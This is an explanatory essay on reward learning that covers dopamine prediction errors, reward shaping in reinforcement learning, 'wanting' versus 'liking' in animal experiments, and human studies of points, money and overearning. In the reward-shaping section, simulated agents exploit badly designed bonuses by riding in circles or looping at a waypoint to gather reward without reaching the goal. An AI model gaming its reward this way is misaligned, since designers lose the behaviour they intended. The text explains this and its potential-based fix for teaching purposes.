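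But the light differed from a "victory" screen because it signaled the monkey to reach for the lever, not that the monkey had succeeded. The drop in firing also shows that the light had not simply replaced the juice, since the neurons' activity still depended on whether juice came. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2025) similarly warns against equating cues that predict a reward with instrumental desires. It treats such a cue as more like an indicator of a desire the animal already has.

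The dopamine spike also does not simply move from a reward to the events that precede it. *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017) found that in mice, the response to an expected reward shrank within a single session, while the response to the odour that predicted it took weeks to grow. In simple temporal-difference models, the two change together. *Dynamic mesolimbic dopamine signaling during action sequence learning and expectation violation* (2016) found that in rats, the dopamine peak did shift to earlier actions in a sequence, but the response to an earned reward was not significantly different from the response to the same reward when it came free and unexpected.

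Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) provide more direct support in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. They replaced the reward with pulses of light that made dopamine axons in mice release dopamine. An odour came before the pulses, and over training the mice's dopamine began to rise at the odour and dip when the pulses did not follow. The changes were small, about 5 per cent of the response to unexpected water, and researchers still disagree about how far the temporal-difference interpretation holds.

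*Goodhart's Imperius* wrongly says that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, releases dopamine onto other neurons. The dopamine neurons that Schultz and colleagues describe are in the midbrain and send their axons to the frontal cortex, among other places, so the frontal cortex receives dopamine from them.

The essay also describes dopamine both as a "do that again" button and as a shot of pleasure. There is good evidence that dopamine makes animals repeat actions. Mice will press a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (2023) reports that some kept pressing even when they also got a shock to the feet. But an animal can repeat an action without enjoying it, and experiments have shown that "wanting" and "liking" can occur separately.

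### Rewarding progress without rewarding detours

Value spreads back slowly, so designers often speed up learning with reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate steps. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

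The designers wanted the agent to ride towards the goal as a means of reaching it. But they gave riding towards the goal its own reward, so it worked as an end for the agent from the start, rather than as a subgoal that became an end during training.

The waypoint example shows how this goes wrong. The goal is worth 10 and the agent reaches it on the third step, so going there is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 2 for each return to the waypoint, which the agent can manage every two steps by stepping away and back. Looping forever is then worth

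0.9 × 2 + 0.9³ × 2 + 0.9⁵ × 2 + … = 1.8 ÷ (1 − 0.81) ≈ 9.5

This beats 8.1, so the agent never leaves the loop. Experience would eventually correct a stale value, but it won't change this behavior, because looping is the best way to collect these rewards. The goal would have been the better choice with any bonus below 1.71, but the designer could calculate that threshold only by knowing the layout in advance.

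Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of bonus that is safe in any layout. The designer gives each state a potential, Φ, and adds to the reward for each step

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

If the waypoint has a potential of 2 and every other state has 0, the agent gains 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when it enters the waypoint and loses 2 when it leaves. Starting from the waypoint, one loop loses 2 and then gains 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, a net loss of 0.38. Looping forever is therefore worth −0.38 ÷ 0.19 = −2, while going to the goal is worth 8.1 − 2 = 6.1. Going to the goal is better by 8.1, the same margin as with no bonus.

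The same thing happens on every route. When we add up the discounted values of F, each potential along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they cancel. After T steps from a starting state s₀, all that remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first term is 0 if the journey ends in a state with no potential, and shrinks towards 0 if the journey goes on forever. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. Every policy loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

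*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the theorem's converse. If a bonus for steps between states preserves the best policies whatever the layout and the rewards, it must take this form, apart from rescaling all the rewards or adding a constant. A bonus of 1.7 for returning to the waypoint happens to do no harm in our example, but it would in others.

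A single step can still earn a large shaping reward, which matters while the agent is learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) describes a navigation task with lava. The potential is minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the starting distance, and it is 0 in any state that ends the episode. From halfway, the best step towards the goal earns a shaping reward of about 0.12, while stepping into the lava earns 0.5. By the end of the episode, both routes have earned the same discounted total from shaping, so they differ only in the task's own reward. But an agent that has not yet learned what comes next could find the lava more rewarding.

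The ideal potential for each state is its true value. In the waypoint example these values are 8.1, 9 and 10, and every step along the right path then earns exactly 0, including the last, where the agent gets 10 for the goal and gives back 10 for leaving B. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent shaped this way learns the same way as one that begins with those values stored. So an agent can rate its subgoals highly from the start without changing what it should finally pursue, as long as it gives the credit back when it moves on.

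### "Liking" as an early estimate

Animals have a similar problem with delay, because a meal's nutritional value becomes clear only after the gut has processed it. Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, proposes that the pleasure of taste solves this problem by acting as a shaping reward. On this proposal, "liking" is a quick estimate of the food's value. A later signal from the gut drives "wanting" and overrides the estimate if the two differ.

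Dayan tested the idea in simulation. A tasty morsel appeared on 30 per cent of trials and delivered a nutritional reward of 1 about ten steps later. Without "liking", the starting state took a long time to reach its correct value of 0.3. When the taste had a potential of 1 that lasted until digestion, the value reached 0.3 much faster. When the potential faded too soon and digestion was spread over several steps, the value rose quickly, dipped between about trials 200 and 400, and then recovered.

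He then simulated three flavours:

| Flavour | Sweetness | Nutrition | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | Rises very quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Bland but nutritious | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly to a high level |
| Moderate in both | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays |

As far as Dayan knew, nobody had run this experiment on animals, so these are predictions. The sweetness of the empty food stayed the same throughout, so by the end the simulated animal "likes" it without "wanting" it.

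Dayan compares "liking" to a loan that "wanting" has to pay back. This almost reverses Mill's view that pleasure is the end everything else serves, because it treats pleasure as provisional information about something else the animal needs. If the same is true of human ambitions, it might help explain why achieving them can feel flat, since the person would already have enjoyed much of the pleasure on the way, and that amount would be deducted at the end.

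But that goes well beyond the evidence. For an early estimate to stand in for a food's actual value, the brain has to maintain the estimate until the food's effects register, and remember which food caused them. Animals can confuse the effects of nutritious and empty pellets eaten less than two minutes apart, and years may pass between a promotion and its effects on someone's life.

Dayan's proposal also gives little reason to expect false subgoals to last. Sweet food without nutritional value loses its appeal, as a means should when it stops serving its purpose. The model would produce a miser only if something blocked this correction, or if the miser received a bonus that was never taken back.

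### Agents that do well and stay dissatisfied

In the rest of their simulations, Dubey and colleagues asked why creatures would evolve to get used to good things and to compare what they have with something better. They gave their agents a subjective reward with three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward, such as food. Q is the value the agent had stored for the action it took, so the middle part falls as the agent comes to expect more. The last part compares the reward with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The researchers searched for the weights and aspiration levels that led agents to collect the most objective reward.

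Agents collected more food when they learned from comparison. In a 7 × 7 grid with food in a fixed place, agents that learned only from comparison collected about 2,097 units on average over 2,500 steps, while agents that learned only from the food itself collected 1,322. In a grid where the food moved every 1,250 steps, agents that learned only from the food collected 840 units over 5,000 steps. Agents that learned only from comparison collected 2,669, and those that learned from both comparison and expectation collected 2,846.

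In the row of four states, an aspiration level of 0.95 means that each step in an empty state counts as a reward of −0.95, so the agent lowers its value estimates for places it has already visited and tries new ones. Each step at the food counts as only 0.05, so the value of that state settles at 5 instead of 100. When the food moves, the agent soon leaves the old spot, whereas the plain agent stayed there until the end.

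In the simulation, subjective reward stood for happiness. In one task, the agent chose repeatedly among ten options whose payoffs kept drifting, and the best strategy was to raise the aspiration level by 0.005 at every step. Agents that did this collected about 34,600 units, compared with 32,200 for plain agents, though results varied widely between runs. Even so, subjective reward kept falling for the agents that raised their aspirations. When the ten options were almost equally good, comparison made agents less satisfied and didn't help them collect more.

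If an agent lives indefinitely, dissatisfaction from a fixed aspiration level affects only how it learns, not what is best for it. With a discount factor of 0.99, staying with the food is worth 100 and staying in an empty state is worth 0. Subtracting an aspiration level of 0.95 from every reward changes these values to 5 and −95, but the difference is still 100.

Comparison can also make an agent learn badly. In a larger grid, agents went back to the start after each meal, and comparison agents came to value the start so little that they began to avoid the food. One that was on the square next to the food would take three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding the expectation part prevented this, because an agent that expects something bad and gets nothing receives a positive reward.

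Agents can also be made to explore without dissatisfaction. When the ten options had fixed payoffs, the best comparison agents collected about 4,796 units, while an algorithm that favours options it is still uncertain about collected 4,876 with no aspiration level. The algorithm did worse than the comparison agents after a sudden change, which its standard version is not designed to handle. Comparison looks like a low-effort substitute for keeping track of what one doesn't know.

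The simulations therefore suggest why evolution could have favoured creatures that adapt and compare, but they are not evidence that people work this way. The researchers chose the weights and aspiration levels to suit each environment, whereas people form their own aspirations, often by looking at one another. Dubey and colleagues also acknowledge that treating subjective reward as happiness blurs the difference between "wanting" and "liking". Dayan's proposal is not evidence of how people work either, since a mechanism can be useful without being the one brains use. Temporal-difference learning is better supported because researchers have recorded something like δ in living animals.

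The agents' dissatisfaction also differs from an experience gap. An agent learns its values from its subjective rewards, so with a fixed aspiration level it eventually predicts those rewards correctly. At the food, for example, it predicts 0.05 a step and receives 0.05. The agents with rising aspirations come closest to an experience gap. Their values are learned from past rewards and lag behind the rising aspiration level, so they keep predicting slightly more than they receive.

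## Animal experiments on learned rewards and on wanting without liking

Animals will learn to work for objects that are useless to them in themselves, and experimenters can then find out what keeps them working.

### Tokens

In 1936 the psychologist John Wolfe described chimpanzees that had learned to put poker chips into a vending machine to get grapes. They then lifted a weighted handle to earn chips, and worked almost as hard for them as for grapes. They preferred chips that bought a grape to brass chips that bought nothing, and chips worth two grapes to chips worth one. When chips of one colour bought food and chips of another bought water, they mostly chose the colour that suited their hunger or thirst.

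The chips had become rewards, but the chimpanzees, unlike misers, still valued them by what they would buy.

Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertisements, had more trouble with tokens. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that had to drop coins into a metal box to get food. It picked up a coin readily but was reluctant to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds. When it needed two coins to get food, it spent minutes rubbing them together. Pigs that had to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank began eagerly, but after some weeks they kept dropping the coins, rooting at them and tossing them in the air. One pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet.

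Raccoons rub and wash their food, and pigs root for theirs, so the Brelands concluded that the animals had drifted back to what their species does with food. An animal that wants a coin only to exchange it for food should hurry when it is hungrier, but when the Brelands made the pigs hungrier, the rooting got worse. The coins seem to have attracted the animals because of their connection with food, not because the animals had come to care about coins instead of food. The Brelands were reporting their experience as trainers and had no control groups, but other researchers have since studied similar behaviour under controlled conditions.

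### Approaching the signal instead of the food

In a common experiment, a lever slides out of the wall of a rat's cage for a few seconds and withdraws, and then a food pellet drops into a nearby cup. The rat gets the pellet whatever it does. Some rats learn to go to the cup when the lever appears and wait there. Others, which researchers call sign-trackers, run to the lever and sniff, grip and gnaw it before collecting the pellet. Sign-trackers will learn a new task just to make the lever appear.

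Both kinds of rat learn that the lever signals food, so knowing this isn't enough to make the lever attractive. In 2011 Shelly Flagel and colleagues found that the dopamine response shifted from the pellet to the lever in sign-trackers but not in the rats that went to the cup. The temporal-difference account of dopamine may therefore describe some rats better than others.

Animals can keep sign-tracking even when it makes them lose food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams lit a key before giving pigeons grain, but withheld the grain whenever a pigeon pecked the key. Many of the pigeons kept pecking and lost much of their food. But they still got grain on the trials when they didn't peck, so the light still predicted food, and their pecking is not evidence of promotion.

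### Making the food unwanted

Outcome devaluation is a laboratory method for cutting the link between a means and its end. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure. A hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the researchers let it eat pellets until it is full, or give it a drug that makes it sick after eating them. Finally, they return it to the lever and count its presses without giving it any pellets.

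Experimenters withhold the pellets because a rat that got one could learn from it that pressing was no longer worthwhile. If a rat presses less from the start, it must be combining two things it already knows, that pressing brings pellets and that it no longer wants them, so it had been pressing in order to get the pellets.

After moderate training, rats press less for food they no longer want, but after long training they keep pressing. Christopher Adams reported this in 1982, after comparing rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. Allport had cited older evidence that rats keep performing a habit on a full stomach, and Adams's design added a comparison between different amounts of practice. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2022) notes that researchers have not always managed to reproduce the effect in animals.

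Factors other than the number of repetitions also matter. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), each trial began with the lever sliding into the cage. The 13 rats still took account of the food's value after one session, but quickly became insensitive to it with further training. The arriving lever is much like the cue that sign-trackers gnaw, so its attraction may have helped keep the rats pressing.

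When a rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants, most researchers call the pressing a habit rather than an end in itself. They mean that the surroundings trigger the response and the rat doesn't consider what it will bring. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity* (2021) reports a result that fits this explanation. After long training, mice kept pressing the lever when the researchers had devalued the reward, but they licked less and checked for food less often, which shows they had noticed that the reward was worse. To show that a mouse wanted to press for its own sake, researchers would have to see it take an unfamiliar route to reach a lever.

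### Failed attempts to produce the same habits in people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect in 31 people, who pressed keys to earn snacks and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for that snack, while those who had trained for one day pressed less. De Wit and colleagues later tried to produce such habits in five experiments, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's.

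| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials |
| Press a key for snacks (New York) | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Press a key for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

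In the first experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes on one wrist before the test. People cut their responses to the signal for that wrist by 74 per cent on average, and to the signal for the other by 2 per cent. Longer training did not reliably make people less flexible in any of the five experiments. People who had 48 trials with the noise seemed slightly less flexible than those who had 4, but those who had 96 did not.

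In the snack experiments, people sometimes pressed for food they no longer wanted, but they did so about as often after one day of training as after three. Two later teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, found the same pattern and suggested that most people had already formed a habit on the first day. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues offered a different explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026). Someone who is full of chocolate may still be pursuing a goal other than the one the researchers meant to remove, such as earning some chocolate for later or getting the high score they think the experimenter wants.

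The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, then announced that one of the two would now lose money. Longer training still had no effect on how much the 107 students adjusted their behaviour. An analysis of these changes classed 71 students as adjusting strongly. The other 36 adjusted less and tended to rate the losing picture as more pleasant than the first group did. The correlation between these ratings and the change in behaviour was only 0.32, so misplaced goals probably do not explain everything. But the share of students who adjusted strongly was higher after three days of training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), which is hard to explain if people form strong habits within a day.

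Researchers have also tried to reveal habits by changing what the action does. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) describes three experiments in which pressing a key first made a reward more likely and later less likely. People who had trained for three days cut back as much as those who had trained less.

Habits did appear when people had very little time to respond. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), people had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with more practice at one set leaned towards it when they responded within about half a second to a second, but this bias largely disappeared at two and a half to three seconds. *Investigating habits in humans* suggests that people may need weeks or months of repetition to form stronger habits, and few laboratories can study them for that long. Still, someone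 deciding whether to spend another year chasing a promotion has much longer than three seconds, so a habit of this kind is unlikely to determine the decision.

### How researchers measure "wanting" and "liking"

In the 1980s and 1990s, the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson came to think that the brain produces the pull of a reward ("wanting", or incentive salience) and the pleasure of receiving it ("liking") in partly separate ways. The quotation marks distinguish "wanting" from an ordinary desire, such as wanting penicillin for a sick sister. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* that "wanting" can pull someone towards a thing even if they don't consciously expect it to be pleasant.

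Researchers measure "wanting" by how quickly an animal approaches a reward, how hard it works to get it, and whether it seeks out or gnaws the cue. Bosulu, Allaire and colleagues (2022), in *“Wanting” versus “needing” related value*, describe "wanting" as the product of a cue and the current state of the dopamine system. Hunger, drugs or strong emotion can change that state, so the same cue may trigger stronger "wanting" at one time than another.

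Researchers measure "liking" in rats by putting a little liquid in the animal's mouth and filming its face. Rats and human babies both lick their lips at sugar and gape at something bitter. Berridge and Robinson found that rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of the brain would starve with food in front of them, yet their faces reacted normally to sugar. This is strong evidence that a rat can "like" food without "wanting" it, as Dayan's simulated animal did with food that was sweet but not nourishing. The reverse case, in which an animal "wants" something it doesn't "like", matters more for understanding disappointing success.

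### The rod that gave shocks

Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020), in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, produced an extreme version of that case. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala of rats respond to laser light. A 9-centimetre metal rod stuck out from the wall of the test chamber and shocked any rat that touched it. The laser came on whenever a rat went within 2 centimetres of the rod. Control rats received a virus that did not make their neurons respond to light.

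The control rats touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Many also kicked bedding over it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. The stimulated rats kept coming back to the rod and, in 20-minute sessions, took an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. About two-thirds of them chewed the rod, and by the third day the group spent an average of 81 seconds a session chewing it. When the researchers put a large block in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it to reach the rod, about five times each.

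The rats flinched at every shock, as the control rats did, so the stimulation had apparently not made the shocks pleasant. When the researchers switched the laser off for a day, the rats almost stopped chewing after the first shock and some began to bury the rod, so they evidently knew that it hurt. Warlow and colleagues call their result perhaps the strongest demonstration so far of "wanting" without any "liking". However, they inferred the lack of "liking" from flinches and defensive behaviour, because they did not score the rats' facial reactions to the rod. An earlier study scored facial reactions to sugar, and found that the same stimulation made rats pursue sugar harder without making them "like" it more.

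To test whether the rats put up with the shocks because they enjoyed the stimulation, the researchers let them turn on the laser by touching an empty metal spout. Only 7 of 29 rats did so often, and those of the 7 in the shock-rod group were no more drawn to the rod than the rest of that group. The researchers also tried a dummy rod that looked almost the same and turned on the laser but gave no shock. Stimulated rats never chewed it, and touched it no more often than control rats did. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the stimulation amplifies the attraction of things that already arouse the animal, whether pleasant or painful, and does little to make a dull piece of metal attractive.

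The same stimulation had different effects in other situations. Rats that received it while earning sugar pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and rats that received it while earning cocaine did the opposite. But when the researchers paired the stimulation with a tone that came before a shock the rats could not escape, the rats froze more at the tone, as if they were more afraid.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, looked for the neurons responsible for rats' attraction to the shock rod. Stimulating only neurons with one type of dopamine receptor, called D1, was enough to produce it. These rats took about 14 shocks a session over the first three days, roughly as many as rats in which all types of neuron were stimulated, while control rats took fewer than 2. Stimulating neurons with D2 receptors, or neurons that release a stress-related chemical called CRF, did not attract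 rats to the rod, though the D2 group had only four rats. The D1 rats took about 2 shocks when the laser was off, and between 11 and 12 when it was turned back on the next day.

The rats could have received the stimulation without shocks by standing close to the rod and not touching it, but none did. Nguyen and Berridge take this as further evidence that the rats were not simply seeking the laser stimulation. They also argue that the shocks increased the rats' attraction to the rod, because stimulation increased touching, compared with controls, only when the rod was electrified.

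The raw counts make that last argument less convincing. Stimulated rats touched the dummy rod 18 to 20 times, which is more often than they touched the shock rod, and control rats touched the dummy about 26 times. Perhaps the stimulation only stopped the rats from avoiding the shock rod, and they explored it as they would any harmless object. But this would not explain why the rats in the first experiment chewed the shock rod and never the dummy, or why they worked to hear a sound they had heard near it. (Nguyen and Berridge repeated the sound test with weaker results. Their rats poked their noses into holes more often on the day they could earn the sound, but did not learn which hole produced it.)

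Nguyen and Berridge caution that the rats may have "wanted" the rod and not the shocks. On that reading, the rod had become a cue, the rats were sign-tracking towards it as others do towards a lever, and the pain was a consequence of their approach. Warlow and colleagues had noticed that their rats sniffed closely around the rod rather than throwing themselves on it, and sometimes held a paw back for a moment before their fascination brought them too near.

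Under either interpretation, the rats had not turned a subgoal into an end, because the rod had never been a means to anything they needed. Their interest in it also largely disappeared on the day the laser stayed off.

### Rolls's objection

The neuroscientist Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, doubts that "wanting" and "liking" separate much in ordinary life. In his view, hunger normally makes an animal want food by making the food more pleasant. In his group's experiments, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded to the taste of a food when the monkeys were hungry, and stopped responding when the monkeys had eaten enough of it. People who ate one food until they were full rated its taste as no longer pleasant, or even slightly unpleasant. If they were then offered a different food, they found it pleasant and ate more.

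Rolls accepts that wanting and liking can separate. For example, drugs that block dopamine made people less eager to have more of a food or a drug but did not lower their ratings of its pleasure. He thinks such cases mostly involve addiction or artificial interference with dopamine. The shock-rod experiments fit that description, since they relied on a laser in the rat's amygdala.

His evidence is strong for hunger and food, but it does not rule out that cues can make healthy people want something. Bosulu and colleagues cite experiments in which cues for M&M's, or pictures of cigarettes shown to smokers, led people to consume more even after they had had enough. The monkey experiments also provide little evidence about pleasure by themselves, because the researchers judged what the monkeys wanted by whether they reached for the food. The human ratings are better evidence because they measure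 pleasure separately from eating.

The dispute is therefore mainly about how often "wanting" and "liking" separate, and by how much. Laser experiments on animals can show that the two are separable, but they can't show whether an ordinary career is enough to separate them in people.

### From rats to ambitions

If "wanting" can grow without "liking", a person could strive hard for a position and get little pleasure from it without having made a mistake in reasoning. This might explain some disappointing successes. If so, the desire should be strongest when a cue is present, such as a rival's new title or a colleague's corner office, and should vary with the person's state. An ambition that someone plans for calmly over twenty years, without such cues, probably depends more on beliefs about what the position will bring, or on valuing it for its own sake.

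People also sometimes seek out painful things for reasons that rats don't have. In an experiment that Nguyen and Berridge mention, volunteers who had said they would pay to avoid an electric shock spent 15 minutes alone with nothing to do except press a button that shocked them. Several pressed it, and one pressed it 190 times. Nguyen and Berridge suggest that this person may have "wanted" what hurt, but boredom or curiosity would also explain it, and the number of presses is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

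Brain scans do not settle whether people can want something without liking it, because most involve rewards that give little direct pleasure. Bosulu and colleagues combined 22 studies of "wanting", in which the rewards were mostly money or points. Zou and colleagues warn researchers not to treat news of winning money as pleasure in the sense that a sweet taste is pleasure. The brain's response to winning two dollars may reflect how someone evaluates the result and not how much they enjoy it.

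None of these designs can measure an experience gap either, because they can't show how a rat expected to feel. The rat's face shows how it reacts to sugar, and its dopamine neurons may show whether the sugar was better or worse than predicted.

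## Laboratory experiments on points, money and overwork

Money works much like the poker chips that chimpanzees learned to earn, in that people can't eat it but can exchange it for things they want. In *Medium Maximization*, Hsee and colleagues (2003) called this kind of token a medium, which people receive as the immediate reward for their effort and which has no value except in exchange. In their experiments, adding a medium changed what people chose, though it should make no difference if the work and the final outcomes stay the same.

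### Points for ice cream

One group of students could work six minutes for a gallon of vanilla ice cream or seven minutes for a gallon of pistachio. According to *Medium maximization*, AcaWiki's summary of the paper, about three quarters chose the six-minute task. This is unsurprising, since the task was shorter and most people prefer vanilla.

A second group had the same choice, except that the shorter task earned 60 points and the longer one 100. Students could exchange 50 to 99 points for vanilla, but needed 100 for pistachio. More than half now chose the longer task and took the pistachio.

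The longer task earned about 14 points a minute and the shorter one 10, so the longer task looked more rewarding. Hsee and colleagues call this an illusion of advantage. They describe two other illusions, which are easiest to see with invented numbers.

A medium can make an uncertain outcome look certain. Suppose one task pays $5, and another earns 100 points that buy a ticket with a 50% chance of winning $8. The second task is worth only $4 on average, but it can feel safe because the worker is sure to get the points.

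A medium can also hide diminishing returns. Suppose each hour of work earns 100 points. The first hour's points bring a benefit of 10, the second hour's add 4, and the third hour's add only 1. If losing an hour of leisure takes away 3, the worker should stop after two hours. But someone who watches the points sees the third hour earn as many as the first. This illusion of linearity is the one most like ordinary overwork, because an hourly wage stays the same while each extra dollar tends to matter less.

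The ice-cream result has another possible explanation, which is that students may have thought pistachio was the better ice cream because it required more points. *Means versus Ends*, Hsieh's (2013) dissertation on reward schemes, describes an experiment by van Osselaer, Alba and Manchanda that avoids this problem. Two airlines offered the same reward for the same purchases and gave the same total number of points, but they divided the points differently among the purchases. Most people chose the airline that gave more points for the first purchase, although this brought the reward no closer.

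None of this shows that people wanted points for their own sake. Someone under one of these illusions still wants the ice cream or the flight, but has misjudged how well the points lead to it. Hsieh quotes the frequent flyer in the film *Up in the Air*, who says of his air miles, "The miles are the goal." The researchers would have had to announce that points no longer bought ice cream, and then offer more points, to find out whether any student wanted points in the way he wants miles.

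### How far the effect holds up

Hsieh tried a similar experiment with 69 people, who imagined putting $5,000 into a three-year deposit at one of two bank branches. The branch five minutes away gave a $100 bonus at once, and the branch six minutes away gave $150 after three years. In a pretest, 86 per cent of people preferred $100 now. For some participants, the branches first gave 100 or 150 points, which then earned the same bonuses. Before choosing, each participant read an invented article arguing either that economies can change or that their basic character is fixed.

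| Article | Chose the farther branch without points | Chose it with points |
|---|---|---|
| Economies can change | 16% | 53% |
| Economies are fixed | 50% | 42% |

Hsieh concluded that people who believe in change pay more attention to the process, and so to the points. But each group had only about 17 people, and the 50 per cent is hard to explain when only 14 per cent of people in the pretest preferred to wait. If the 50 per cent is due to chance, the contrast between the two articles may be too. Waiting is also not obviously a mistake, since getting $150 after three years instead of $100 now is a return of more than 14 per cent a year.

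In a later experiment in the dissertation, Hsieh used advertising to direct people's attention to the final reward, but those who believed in change remained just as susceptible to the illusion created by points. Reminding people of the final reward may therefore not always correct the illusion.

People can also value a medium too little. In *How does the perceived value of a medium of exchange depend*, Spiller and Ariely (2020) ran two experiments, one of them on gift cards, with 2,205 people in total. People would pay less for a card that worked at both a shop they liked and a much less attractive one than for a card that worked only at the first, even though they could ignore the second shop. Spiller and Ariely think people average the values of the different uses. Someone who values the best use at $10 and the other at $6 would then value the card at $8, although it is worth $10 to them.

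People who wanted the gift cards as ends in themselves would have had no reason to care about the second shop. Participants seem to have valued the cards by their uses, though clumsily, and they showed no sign of the error when they had first said which use they preferred. However, a gift card in an experiment has had little time to become an end, unlike air miles someone has collected for twenty years.

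### Chocolates that nobody could take home

In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rising productivity would let people work far fewer hours by 2030. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) reports that output per hour in the United States more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. People may be saving for retirement or for their children, or they may like their jobs, so these figures don't show that they work too much.

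In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues designed experiments to remove such reasons. Participants sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. They could press a key to interrupt it with a short noise like the sawing of wood, which stood for work. "High earners" got a chocolate for every 20 noises and "low earners" got one for every 120. Afterwards they could eat their chocolates, but they knew from the start that they couldn't take any with them.

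High earners expected to eat 3.75 chocolates on average, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Mindless accumulation*, a post on a forum about early retirement. They earned 10.7 and ate 4.3. Low earners earned 2.5. Multiplying the chocolates by their price gives a rough idea of how much each group worked:

| | High earners | Low earners |
|---|---|---|
| Noises per chocolate | 20 | 120 |
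| Chocolates earned | 10.7 | 2.5 |
| Noises needed to earn them | 214 | 300 |
| Noises needed for 4 chocolates | 80 | 480 |

High earners could have earned all the chocolate they wanted by listening to about 80 noises, but they listened to more than twice as many. Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. People who stop when they are tired do about the same amount of work whatever it pays, so they earn too much when the pay is good.

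A participant who was going to eat four chocolates and leave the rest had no use for an eighth. The experimenters had set things up so that earning more no longer meant eating more, yet participants kept earning. This looks as if earning had been promoted from a subgoal to an end. But the test works only if participants had in mind that the extra chocolates were no use to them, and they may not have been thinking about that.

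The researchers tested this by reminding some participants to think about how many rewards they wanted before they started work. This time the rewards were jokes, and the computer showed participants all the jokes they had earned within three minutes, so anyone who earned too many had no time to enjoy them. The best number was 6.6 on average. Participants who went straight to work earned 11.3 jokes, while those who got the reminder earned 6.9 and were happier at the end. Someone who had come to want a large collection of jokes for its own sake would not have cut back so easily.

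The chocolate experiment is harder to reconcile with this. If the high earners themselves predicted that they would eat 3.75 chocolates, they had already thought about the number and still earned almost three times as many. However, the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness* mentions only a separate group of people, who heard the procedure described and judged four chocolates to be the best number. In any case, predicting how much one will eat is different from deciding how much to earn. The experiments also differ in that extra jokes made the others less enjoyable, while extra chocolates were only wasted.

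In another experiment, participants had to listen to only 10 noises to earn a chocolate. After earning 12 chocolates, some participants saw a message that they had reached the limit, though they could keep listening to the noise. Others could keep earning. Those with the limit listened to less noise and more music, and rated themselves as happier.

The limit shows that people were not pressing the key for fun, but not why they wanted the chocolates. Someone collecting chocolates for their own sake would also stop pressing once it brought no more. The happiness ratings are slightly more informative, since a limit ought to frustrate a collector, but the people with the limit also heard less of an unpleasant noise, which may have affected their ratings.

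Overearning therefore seems to result mostly from inattention. Some participants may also have treated the chocolates as a score, or assumed that the experimenters wanted them to work. Hsee thinks people may accumulate money in the same way, but doesn't claim that the results apply directly to real life. People have many more chances to notice that they have enough during a career than during a short experiment, though they also have better reasons to keep earning.

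### Activities that merge with their goals

Work can also become attractive in itself. *A structural model of intrinsic motivation* (Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues, 2018) explains this by means-ends fusion, in which a person experiences an activity and its goal as one thing. In this theory, fusion is stronger when the activity and the goal have occurred together many times, the connection between them is unique, the two seem similar, and the goal arrives soon after the activity.

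Running to feel energetic meets most of these conditions if the runner feels energetic on every run. Someone who runs to avoid getting heart disease at seventy meets few of them, and will probably keep seeing running as a chore.

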